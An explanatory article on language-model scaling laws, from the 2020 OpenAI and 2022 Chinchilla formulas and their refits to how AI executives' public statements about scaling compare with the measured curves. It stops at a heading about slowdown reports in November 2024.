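# Claims of unlimited scaling by AI developers: what was promised and how it has held up

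## What is a scaling law, and what does it predict?

In artificial intelligence, a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to the resources used to train it. The best-known ones describe large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. As a developer gives a language model more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more text and more computing power, its error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve. The curve is regular enough that engineers use measurements on small models to estimate the error of a large one and plan its training. Since 2020, AI companies have also cited these curves in papers, interviews, essays and pitches to investors as grounds for saying that more scale will keep bringing better AI, sometimes with no stated limit.

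Researchers were measuring scaling laws before today's chatbots existed. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) lists work by Cortes and colleagues from 1993 and by Hestness and colleagues from 2017 among the early measurements. But the public argument rests mostly on two later papers, one from OpenAI in 2020 and one from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2022.

### Tokens, loss, parameters and compute

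A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over many tokens. A model with a loss of 1.94 is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. A loss of zero would mean predicting every token correctly with certainty.

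Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Researchers write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens. Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, measured in FLOP. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so C is roughly 6 × N × D. With a fixed compute budget, a developer who trains a bigger model must therefore use less training text, and vice versa.

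Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of text, which produces a base model. Developers then train the base model further, for instance with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers or completed tasks. The two famous scaling laws cover only pretraining, so they don't predict the effects of later training or how useful people will find the finished model.

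### The 2020 laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained a wide range of models on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Several of them, including Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. The main models were all transformers, the standard neural-network design for language. The team varied the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute, and recorded the loss each time.

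When any two of the three inputs were plentiful, the loss followed a power law in the third. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always shrinks the loss by the same proportion. For compute, the formula is L = (c/C)^0.050, where L is the loss, C is the compute, and c is a constant that depends on how the text is split into tokens. The exponent, 0.050, determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows.

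| Input | Exponent | Loss after doubling it | Loss after a tenfold increase | Range measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% lower | 16% lower | 768 to 1.5 billion |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6% lower | 20% lower | 22 million to 23 billion |
| Training compute, well allocated | 0.050 | 3% lower | 11% lower | about eight powers of ten |

The arrangement of the parameters mattered surprisingly little. When the team changed the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 but kept the parameter count the same, the loss changed by only a few per cent. The paper was influential in large part because it suggested that, within one general design, the number of parameters mattered much more than their arrangement.

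The exponents are small, however. With an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, and the economic case against endless scaling starts from that number. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that because the relations are power laws, "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale". Each equal addition of an input reduces the loss by less than the one before. Dwyer (2026), in *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws*, a review of this literature, makes the same point about the 2020 results. Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues (2026), in *Is More Data Worth the Cost?*, found diminishing returns even in a stripped-down model with 2.4 million trainable parameters. When they trained it on increasingly large slices of a news archive, about 30 per cent of the data gave about 90 per cent of the accuracy that the whole archive gave.

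The 2020 paper also recommended using ten times the compute to train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," the team wrote, and the industry followed this advice for two years.

### Chinchilla

By early 2022 OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion. Their developers had trained all three on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that this was a poor use of the money. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters and on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

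L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7

A/N^0.34 is the loss from the model having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^0.28 is the loss from finite training on a finite sample of text. Together they make up the reducible loss, and both shrink towards zero as N and D grow. E is the irreducible loss, which does not shrink because text is partly unpredictable. After "she ordered a cup of", the next word is sometimes "tea" and sometimes "coffee", and no amount of training can remove that uncertainty. Even a perfect language model therefore cannot bring the loss to zero, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) notes.

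This formula changes the best way to divide compute between model size and training data. The DeepMind team estimated the best split by three methods, and all three indicated that parameters and tokens should grow at close to the same rate. With ten times the compute, the best model would be roughly three times larger and trained on three times as much text. In practice, the rule of thumb became about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 and Gopher had used one or two.

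Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the difference between their answer and the earlier team's to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment of the parameters is. Developers normally lower it over the course of a run. The 2020 experiments used the same schedule for every model, so a loss measured partway through came from a model whose learning rate was still high, and it looked worse than the loss from a short run with its own schedule would have. This biased the earlier team's advice towards larger models. Most of the 2020 runs also used much smaller models than Hoffmann's, many under 100 million parameters, and the curve bends slightly as models grow.

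DeepMind then tested its prediction by training a new model, Chinchilla, with Gopher's compute budget but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). On MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60.0. It also had a lower prediction error on every part of a large text collection called the Pile, but the team warned that the extra training text might have included some of the test material, and put more weight on the exam results. For a model of Gopher's size and training, the formula gives a size penalty of only 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25. Most of the avoidable error therefore came from too little text, and adding parameters could have reduced the error by at most 0.05.

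This was good evidence for scaling laws, because the team used curves fitted to small runs to choose a configuration that nobody had tried at that budget, and it performed better than the alternatives. It was also evidence that developers can waste money for two years by following a curve that was presented confidently but was wrong.

The 20-to-1 rule covers only how to reach the lowest loss for a given training budget. A developer who expects millions of users must also consider running costs, and each use of a smaller model costs less. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers now deliberately train small models on far more text than the rule specifies, accepting less efficient training in return for lower running costs.

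### A worked example

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values, the formula gives a size penalty of 0.083 and a data penalty of 0.163, which add to the floor of 1.69 for a total of about 1.94. From this starting point, each step multiplies both the parameters and the tokens by ten, which takes 100 times the compute.

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain on the previous row |
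|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | 1.937 | |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.124 | 1.814 | 0.123 |
| 10,000 | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.062 | 1.752 | 0.061 |
| 1,000,000 | 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 0.032 | 1.722 | 0.031 |

The first hundredfold increase lowers the total loss by 6 per cent and cuts the reducible loss in half. A speaker can make the same result sound disappointing or impressive by citing only one of these figures. In the earlier comparison, the model goes from choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens to choosing among 6.1, and it can never get below 5.4.

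The formula predicts further gains at every larger scale, but they shrink. Each row of the table uses 100 times the compute of the row above and lowers the loss by half as much. All further rows together cannot lower it by more than 0.247, the gap between Chinchilla's predicted loss and the irreducible loss. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) notes that the irreducible part remains even with infinite size and infinite data, so the curve necessarily flattens as a model approaches it. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) adds that at large enough budgets, all sensible ways of dividing the compute between model size and data give practically the same loss, and scaling laws stop being useful for planning. Critics who point to diminishing returns and a floor are therefore describing parts of the same formula that developers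 cite.

The formula does not show how much the last 0.247 matters. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) extended the scaling laws from text to images, video and mathematics, where the curves visibly bent towards a floor. The researchers then took image models that were already close to that floor and trained them further to recognise what a picture showed. Recognition kept improving with model size, following a power law well past the point where the prediction error had begun to level off. They suggested that a good deal of meaning may sit in the "last few bits". This is the best argument against reading the table above as proof that scaling is nearly finished, though the experiment used pictures only 32 pixels on a side and provides no direct evidence about language.

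### How well anyone knows the floor

The constants in the worked example are less exact than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research group Epoch AI, tried to reproduce the fit. DeepMind had not released the underlying data, so the researchers recovered 240 data points from the position and colour of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts. DeepMind's published constants fitted those points badly. They also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the ratio of 20 that DeepMind had used and its other two methods supported.

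There were two causes. First, DeepMind rounded the constants for print. At typical dataset sizes, rounding the data exponent alone, from 0.2849 to 0.28, increases the data penalty by about 13 per cent. Second, the fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over data points instead of summing them, which the DeepMind team confirmed. This mistake also explained why the paper reported error margins so narrow that, by the Epoch group's estimate, they would have required some 600,000 training runs.

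The refitted formula is L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366 (rounded here; the calculations below use the full figures). It restores the 20-to-1 ratio, so the practical advice still holds, but it raises the floor from 1.69 to 1.82. In the worked example, Chinchilla's loss is now 1.97 and falls to 1.89 with 100 times the compute, a drop of 4.4 per cent. The room left for improvement at Chinchilla's scale shrinks by more than a third, from 0.247 to 0.157. The original constants predict a loss of 1.814 for the run with 100 times the compute, which is just below the new floor, so under the refitted formula no model could ever reach it.

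*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that the floor is the hardest constant to estimate because its effect is visible only when the model, the data and the length of training are all large at once, which is the most expensive kind of run. In 2020, Henighan and colleagues could fit a floor for images and video but wrote that they had no meaningful estimate for language. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, still had to use a range. Their central value is 0.317 per byte of text (so it is not comparable with 1.69), and they repeat their fits for floors from 0.260 to 0.334.

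This uncertainty grows quickly outside the measured range. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way to four sets of training runs from the literature, then looked for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. The alternatives are hard to tell apart within the range of the data, but at 300 times the largest training compute, their estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differ by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Some of that spread comes from fitting programs that stop short of the best fit, but better programs would not remove it all. On artificial data, two fits within 1 per cent of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a different formula, reports errors for the Chinchilla formula on held-out runs that are roughly three to seven times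 as large far outside the fitted range as inside it.

The curves are still useful for their original purpose. A laboratory that extrapolates by a factor of ten, checks the result, and fits the curve again will catch its mistakes, but public promises about models thousands of times larger are made without such checks.

### What the original papers said about limits

Taken literally, the 2020 formula predicts that the loss approaches zero as compute goes to infinity. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their data, but they wrote that the trends "must eventually level off" because natural language has some inherent unpredictability.

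They also found a contradiction in their own results, which gives a second, more specific reason why the laws must fail. If a developer spends compute in the recommended way, most of it goes into bigger models, and the amount of text grows slowly, roughly as C^0.26. According to the data law, the loss can then fall no faster than about C^-0.03, but the compute law has it falling as C^-0.050. On logarithmic axes these are two straight lines with different slopes, so they have to cross. Beyond the crossing, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows, so at least one of them must be wrong by then.

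The team estimated that the crossing would occur at about 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, or 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of about 1.7. They said these figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They also conjectured that the crossing might mark the point where a transformer has extracted all the reliable information in text.

The industry approached the crossing point sooner than the paper's phrase "many orders of magnitude away" suggests. Gopher and Chinchilla each used nearly 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about two-thirds of the crossing value. By then, however, the argument no longer held, because it assumed that text would grow slowly, and the Chinchilla recipe makes text grow as fast as the model, roughly as C^0.5. At that rate, the 2020 data law has loss falling as about C^-0.048, which is almost the slope of the compute law, so the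 lines no longer cross anywhere near that value. The episode only partly supports later claims of unlimited scaling. The carefully derived limit depended on a mistaken way of dividing compute between model size and text, but the other reason for a limit, the unpredictability of text, does not depend on any recipe.

Hoffmann and colleagues also listed limits to their work. They had only two comparable runs at large scale, Chinchilla and Gopher, and no tests at intermediate scales. At high compute, the best model size bent away from a pure power law, so they might still be overestimating how large models should be. Their runs used less than one full pass over the training data, so they had not tested what happens when a developer runs short of text and has to repeat it. They also acknowledged "significant uncertainty extrapolating out many orders of magnitude".

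Scaling laws began as observations with no theory to explain them. Without one, Kaplan and colleagues wrote, "it's difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted". In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) have since predicted the data exponent from two measurable properties of a text collection: how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to guess as the model sees more of the preceding text. Their predictions closely match the exponents they measured on two small collections. They say theirs is the first theory to do this for any modern language model. It covers the case where data is the bottleneck, and it does not yet predict where the curve for a leading commercial model will bend.

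### Three strengths of claim

Public statements about scaling differ in how far they go beyond the measurements, and it helps to sort them by strength.

A **trend claim** is a claim that the pattern has held so far. Kaplan and colleagues made one when they reported "no signs of deviation" at the upper end of their data. Anyone with the measurements can check it, and someone who makes a trend claim isn't predicting anything about the next model.

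A **forecast claim** is a claim that the pattern will hold for a stated time or over a stated range, such as the next three years or the next hundredfold increase in compute. DeepMind's prediction that a 70-billion-parameter model would beat Gopher on the same budget was a forecast claim, and it could have proved false. The 2020 paper's statement that "larger models will continue to perform better" is looser, and it counts as a forecast only because the paper also gives a rough point where the laws must stop holding.

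A **no-limit claim** is the claim that the pattern has no end in sight, or no end at all. No finite number of training runs can confirm that there is no end at all. The Chinchilla formula supports a no-limit claim only in the narrow sense that the predicted loss never quite stops falling. The total gain still to come is finite and already small, which contradicts the claim in the sense most listeners would care about. A no-limit claim about AI therefore needs support beyond the scaling laws for loss, either a reason to think that abilities keep growing while the loss flattens or another kind of scaling.

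## What did AI developers tell the public about scaling before late 2024?

In May 2018, more than a year and a half before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws, OpenAI told a general audience that the computing power used for AI was growing extraordinarily fast. Over the next six years, AI developers repeated and extended that message in papers, tweets, podcasts and essays. They usually attached conditions, but their listeners often forgot them.

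### Computing power becomes the story, 2018 to 2020

*AI and compute*, a 2018 OpenAI blog post, charted the largest known training runs, from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The compute used in these runs had doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than 300,000-fold. Under Moore's law, by which computing power doubles every two years, it would have grown sevenfold. OpenAI concluded that if the trend continued, people should prepare for "systems far outside today's capabilities".

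OpenAI's chart shows how much compute developers used but doesn't measure how well the resulting systems performed. OpenAI connected the two in one cautious sentence, saying that within many current domains, more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance". The rest describes the trend in spending and hardware and briefly forecasts that the growth could continue for "several more years". OpenAI attached clear conditions to this forecast: cost would eventually limit how many chips a developer could run at once, physics would limit each chip's efficiency, and past growth could not show how long future growth would last.

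In the post, OpenAI also reasoned that absolute limits were far away, because the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware and the biggest training runs used equipment worth only a few million. That gap was misleading, because training runs were growing tenfold every year. Starting from five million dollars, the hardware for one run would cost a trillion dollars in a little over five years at constant prices, or a little over six if chips became twice as good for the money every two years.

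Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, went further than the post and argued from the trend that "near-term AGI" was plausible. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. Garfinkel objected in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the same data could easily support the opposite conclusion. If the progress since 2012 took 300,000 times more compute, then each advance required more compute than it had seemed to, and progress should slow down once budgets stop growing so fast.

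The next text that people in the field still cite is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay for other researchers by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributed this to the falling price of computation. Researchers who build human knowledge into a system do well for a few years, but then much cheaper computing arrives and favours the methods that can use it. This is a trend claim about which kind of research wins, and it includes no curve or rate of improvement.

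Sutton's argument and the OpenAI chart are often cited together, but they describe different trends. Sutton's argument depends on computation getting cheaper, which happens whether or not a given laboratory spends more. The growth in OpenAI's chart came mainly from researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. An argument that combines the two to claim that rapid growth is inevitable is weaker than either one alone.

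OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020, describing a model more than 100 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2. The paper was written for researchers and was fairly cautious. In listing the model's limitations, it said that scaling up this kind of system might eventually reach the limit of what predicting the next word can teach, and that this might already be happening. Two years later, Branwen recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the paper had met "no fanfare and much scoffing", because many readers saw a huge expense for moderate gains in test scores.

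Gwern Branwen, a writer who worked for none of the developers, argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that neural networks keep gaining new abilities as they absorb more data and compute. On this account, GPT-3 "did not run into diminishing or negative returns". A few months earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had written that their laws implied diminishing returns. The two statements are compatible, but to see this a reader had to notice that Kaplan's team was describing the loss and Branwen was describing what the model could do. From then on, most public discussion of scaling was about abilities.

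### "The Game is Over"

In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could perform hundreds of tasks, from controlling a robot arm to writing poetry. An opinion article in The Next Web compared Gato to a games console with 600 games stored on it and denied that it was a step towards AGI. On 14 May Nando de Freitas, a research leader at DeepMind, replied on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

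Those nine words became the standard example of a developer claiming that scale is everything. In the same tweet, de Freitas said he meant making models bigger, but also safer, more efficient with compute and faster to run, with better memory, more types of input and innovative data. In the next tweet he wrote that solving "these scaling challenges is what will deliver AGI" and that this needed research, such as S4, a network design for handling longer memory. He was therefore using "scale" to cover a large part of ordinary AI research. The main thing he ruled out was "philosophy about symbols", meaning the view that AI needs explicit logical symbols like those earlier researchers programmed by hand.

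He predicted that a line of work would reach AGI, but he didn't say when, how much each further increase in scale would help, or whether the gains would ever stop.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of deep learning, named the position "Scaling-Uber-Alles". In the passage that The Next Web reprinted, he admitted that the name was "not entirely fair", because de Freitas knew that making models bigger would not be enough. Later that year, Marcus defined the position as the idea that AGI might come from greater scale "without fundamental new innovation", and reported that people now generally called it scaling maximalism.

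Scaling also had critics inside the industry. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, answered de Freitas the same month. The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* reported his view that some basic ideas were still missing, including a way for machines to learn how the world works by observing it, and that making existing systems larger would not by itself supply them. He has since called large language models a dead end. Altman later dismissed that judgement, saying that betting against their scaling "feels quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*.

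LeCun and de Freitas could agree on every measured scaling law and still disagree about whether prediction is the right thing to learn, because those laws only describe how prediction error changes with scale.

### GPT-4, and an era that was supposedly ending

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, brought the phrase "predictable scaling" to a wide readership. The report used the phrase in a narrow sense. Engineers had predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and how often it would solve a selected group of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth. Both predictions were close, but the report added that some other abilities remained hard to predict. This was the best kind of forecast claim because it had a stated range and a result, though outsiders could not repeat the exercise. GPT-4 was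 the first of OpenAI's GPT models for which the company withheld even the number of parameters, according to The Decoder's *Large language models*.

A month later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to say the opposite. At an event at MIT in April 2023 he said "we're at the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models", and that OpenAI would improve them in other ways. He compared the race for parameters to chip makers' race for faster clock speeds in the 1990s and 2000s, which ended even though chips kept improving. He objected to treating parameter counts as the measure of progress, but said they might still grow. His objection was reasonable, since Chinchilla had beaten a model four times its size a year earlier.

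The press simplified this as readily as it had simplified de Freitas's remarks. In *Fortune*, Meyer (2023) opened with "Ever-bigger large-language models are not the future" and cited Altman as the authority. Altman had said something weaker, and he seems to have spent part of the following weeks correcting the impression.

Raza Habib, who ran a company that made tools for AI developers, met OpenAI's Sam Altman with about 20 other developers and published a second-hand account of what Altman said. *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* reported that articles about the end of giant models had misrepresented what he meant. According to Habib's notes, OpenAI's internal data suggested that the scaling laws still held and that larger models would still perform better. But the company had made its models "millions of times bigger in just a few years" and could not keep that up, so it would probably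 double or triple their size each year. Habib later replaced the text with a notice that OpenAI had asked for its removal. The removal makes the notes weak evidence of Altman's exact words, but it doesn't show that they were wrong.

"Millions of times" makes more sense as a measure of growth in training compute since OpenAI's earliest language models. It cannot refer to parameters, because GPT-3 had somewhat over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and the figure Semafor reported for GPT-4, which OpenAI never confirmed, was about six times GPT-3's.

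Together, the two reports describe how the scaling laws can hold exactly while progress slows. The laws give the improvement for each multiple of scale, and a developer may eventually be unable to afford further large multiples. By the 2020 parameter law, with plenty of data, a model 1,000 times larger has a loss about 41 per cent lower, while a model three times larger has a loss about 8 per cent lower. A company that moves from 1,000-fold increases to threefold ones will see smaller improvements even if its models still follow the law exactly.

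### The interview in which a developer did say "no limit"

In August 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the people behind the 2020 laws, appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, which has a large following in the AI industry. In Patel's transcript, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Amodei says of scaling up next-word prediction, "There's kind of no limit to it."

Amodei was describing what he had thought years earlier, around the time of OpenAI's first GPT model. He argued that a model has to understand a great deal to predict text really well. To continue "two plus two equals", it needs arithmetic. To continue a story in which Mary puts an object in a room and Chuck takes it away while she is out, it needs to keep track of what Mary believes. Text contains an enormous number of such problems, so a larger model would always have more to learn. The "it" in his statement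 could refer to the scaling or to the supply of things to learn, and the second reading fits the surrounding sentences at least as well. On that reading, Amodei was saying that models can learn a great deal from text, which is a different claim from saying that returns never shrink.

Less than ten minutes earlier, Amodei had said, "We could hit a wall tomorrow." He said developers might run out of data, which on a naive view was not far off, or find that all the compute they could get wasn't enough. The network design might also be wrong. If none of those explained a failure, he would suspect next-word prediction itself. A model learning to program needs to get a few rare tokens right, but training might mostly improve its predictions of common ones, which affect the average error more. The GPT-3 paper contains a similar worry. Amodei thought all of these outcomes unlikely and forecast that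 the scaling laws would probably continue, provided that money lasted and nobody slowed things down for safety or regulatory reasons.

Amodei also said that the loss, which the curves measure, is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, while particular abilities are "very hard to predict". He compared this to being able to predict average weather but not the weather on a particular day. Asked why scaling works, he said nobody knew. He also said that values were not guaranteed to emerge with scale, because a model that learns to predict the world learns facts, which don't determine what values it should have.

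He also admitted a misjudgement. After GPT-3, he had suspected that language models had already learned most of what there was to learn about language, and that reinforcement learning might be a better use of compute than more pretraining. Pretraining then kept producing gains for longer than he expected. That surprise gave him some reason to expect further gains, but it also shows how little he could predict about models' abilities from the curves he had helped fit.

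This is far from an unqualified promise, but scaling laws had become a subject for investors. A month after the podcast, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), a conversation it advertised by asking how far scaling laws could go. Amodei has kept the same general view. In 2026 he told Patel that he still held the hypothesis he had written down in 2017 under the title "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis".

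### 2024: investors, a manifesto and an essay

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published a book-length series of essays (Aschenbrenner, 2024). He began by reporting that talk in San Francisco had moved from $10 billion computing clusters to $100 billion clusters and then to trillion-dollar ones. He measured AI progress in orders of magnitude, or tenfold steps, by adding together growth in physical computing power, gains from better algorithms, and gains from removing obstacles that kept models from using abilities they already had. He told readers that they needed only to believe in straight lines on a graph to find it quite plausible that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

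Aschenbrenner, in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, illustrated the effect of a tenfold step by likening GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-3 to an elementary schooler, a comparison he called "highly imperfect". The caveat is warranted. Under the 2020 law, the hundredfold increase in parameters between those two models lowers the loss by about 30 per cent, but the law gives no way to convert that into years of school. Aschenbrenner based the conversion on his impression of what the models could do, and his forecast depends on the next steps adding about as many school years as the last ones. Still, the forecast has a date, so it is easier to check than most statements from this period.

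In July 2024 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, appeared on a podcast run by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. In the episode, *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on How Far Scaling Laws Will Extend*, he said that "we're not at diminishing marginal returns on scale up", despite what other people thought, and that "there is an exponential here".

Scott probably meant that each new generation of models still brought a worthwhile improvement. He described progress as a series of samples, one every couple of years, because it takes that long to build a new supercomputer and train a model on it. At each sample, models had become cheaper and less fragile and could do more complicated things. But each generation uses many times the compute of the last, so the improvement per generation could stay the same while the improvement per dollar fell steeply. If Scott meant diminishing returns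 in the economist's sense, his statement conflicts with the scaling laws for loss, which do show them.

Scott hedged more than the short version of his views suggests. He couldn't say when the next model would arrive or exactly how good it would be, only that it would "almost certainly be better" at the things that were then brittle. He advised companies to build products that could take a better model if one came, in case "what's been happening for six years now is going to continue". He also said that he had "all kinds of bias" about how many leading models the market needed, which was fair, since Microsoft rents out computing power and by his account had staked a billion dollars on OpenAI early on, after seeing forecasts that later models matched. He expected a flood of speculative money into infrastructure to end as such booms usually do. His views were also simplified in the opposite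 direction. In March 2025, 20VC's *Kevin Scott, CTO @ Microsoft* (2025) listed "Why Scaling Laws are BS" among the topics of another interview with him.

Altman addressed the general public in "The Intelligence Age", an essay he posted on his personal website on 23 September 2024. He wrote that deep learning had worked, that it "got predictably better with scale", as The Decoder quoted him, and that humanity had found an algorithm that could learn any distribution of data. He claimed that, "to a shocking degree of precision", more compute and data made it better at helping people solve hard problems. He wrote that the main thing to know about the future was that "AI is going to get better with scale", and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might be "a few thousand days" away (3,000 days is a little over eight years).

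Altman's essay also includes caveats. VentureBeat highlighted his statement that superintelligence might take longer and his warning that, without enough infrastructure, AI would become a scarce resource that people fight wars over. Building that infrastructure would take a lot of energy and many chips. These caveats concern who gets the benefits and how soon. Altman put no conditions on his claim that AI would get better with scale, and he gave no range over which he expected it to hold.

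Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) pointed out that OpenAI was then closing an investment round of about $6 billion at a valuation of roughly $150 billion, which gave Altman "plenty of incentive" to describe the future in these terms. That incentive is a reason to ask for the range and error bars that the research papers had supplied. It is not evidence that the claim was false, and Altman had held similar views when he had less to gain from them.

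### From the paper to the podium

Altman's phrase "shocking degree of precision" is the clearest example of the shift from claims about loss to claims about abilities. OpenAI had predicted loss with surprising precision, but his essay applied the phrase to AI's usefulness in solving hard problems, for which nobody had a comparable curve. Amodei had explained the difference to Patel a year earlier, using the weather as his example. Altman may well have believed that lower loss and greater usefulness go together, and there was some evidence for this, including the programming problems in the GPT-4 report. But he stated a belief about abilities with a confidence that was justified only for predictions of loss.

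Public statements also left out the range over which scaling had been measured. The 2020 and 2022 papers had stated that range and warned about extrapolating far beyond it. Developers who predicted only their next model, as Scott did, stayed reasonably close to that practice. But "AI is going to get better with scale" sets no upper limit, and the few thousand days do not come from any fitted scaling law.

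Researchers plot scaling laws on logarithmic scales, where each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by ten and a power law is a straight line. Someone who describes the line without mentioning the scale gives an impression of steady progress for steady effort. Under the 2020 compute law, four steps lower the loss by 37 per cent, but the first step adds nine times the original compute and the fourth adds 9,000 times. Aschenbrenner counted the tenfold steps openly and discussed what the clusters would cost. Altman did not mention the logarithmic scale in "The Intelligence Age", but in February 2025 he wrote, as PC Gamer reported, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.

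Some of this is simply explaining a technical result in ordinary terms. Few people outside a laboratory have a use for the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of a probability, so a speaker who wants to explain why it matters has to talk about abilities. But the listener can then no longer tell which part of the statement was measured.

### How many of them claimed there was no limit?

| Speaker or work | Date | Audience | Main condition | Strength |
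|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *AI and compute* | May 2018 | General readers and policymakers | Cost and physics will end the trend | Trend, with a forecast of a few years |
| Sutton | March 2019 | Researchers | Computation keeps getting cheaper | Trend |
| GPT-3 paper | May 2020 | Researchers | Next-word prediction may reach its limits | Trend |
| Branwen | May 2020 | Online readers | Offered as a hypothesis | Trend and undated forecast |
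| De Freitas | May 2022 | Twitter | Research on memory, data and efficiency | Undated forecast of AGI |
| LeCun | May 2022 | Social media | New basic ideas are needed | Denies that scale is enough |
| GPT-4 report | March 2023 | Technical readers | Some abilities stay unpredictable | Forecast, tested |
| Altman | April 2023 | Event at MIT | Parameter counts may still grow | Forecast of a change in method |
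| Amodei | August 2023 | Podcast listeners | Data, money, design or training goal may fail | Forecast; "no limit" of an earlier belief |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | General readers | The human comparison is imperfect | Forecast to 2027 |
| Scott | July 2024 | Investors and founders | Cannot say when or how good | Trend, and forecast of the next generation |
| Altman | September 2024 | General public | Enough chips and energy to share the benefits | Forecast with no stated range |

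Only Amodei used the words "no limit", and he was describing an old intuition in an interview where he also raised several possible limits. None of the others said that scaling would keep producing gains forever. "Unlimited scaling" is mostly critics' summary of what developers said in these years. Even Marcus defines scaling maximalism as the belief that scale can reach AGI without a fundamental new idea, and someone could hold that belief while expecting the returns to run out a year later.

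The weaker no-limit claim, that there is no end in sight, was more common. Altman's September 2024 essay comes closest to it, since he promised improvement with scale and gave no point at which it would stop or slow. Scott's denial of diminishing returns gave his hosts a similar impression, although he made a commitment only about the next generation of models. Critics who took these two statements to mean "no limit" were exaggerating, but neither man had said where the improvement would end.

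## How did the message change after reports of a slowdown?

Within seven weeks of Altman's promise that AI would get better with scale, journalists reported that the newest large models had disappointed the people building them. Developers denied that progress had hit a wall, and over the following year they broadened "scaling" to cover much more than bigger pretraining runs. By the end of 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic still expected large gains but were asking for limits on those gains.

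### Three reports in November 2024

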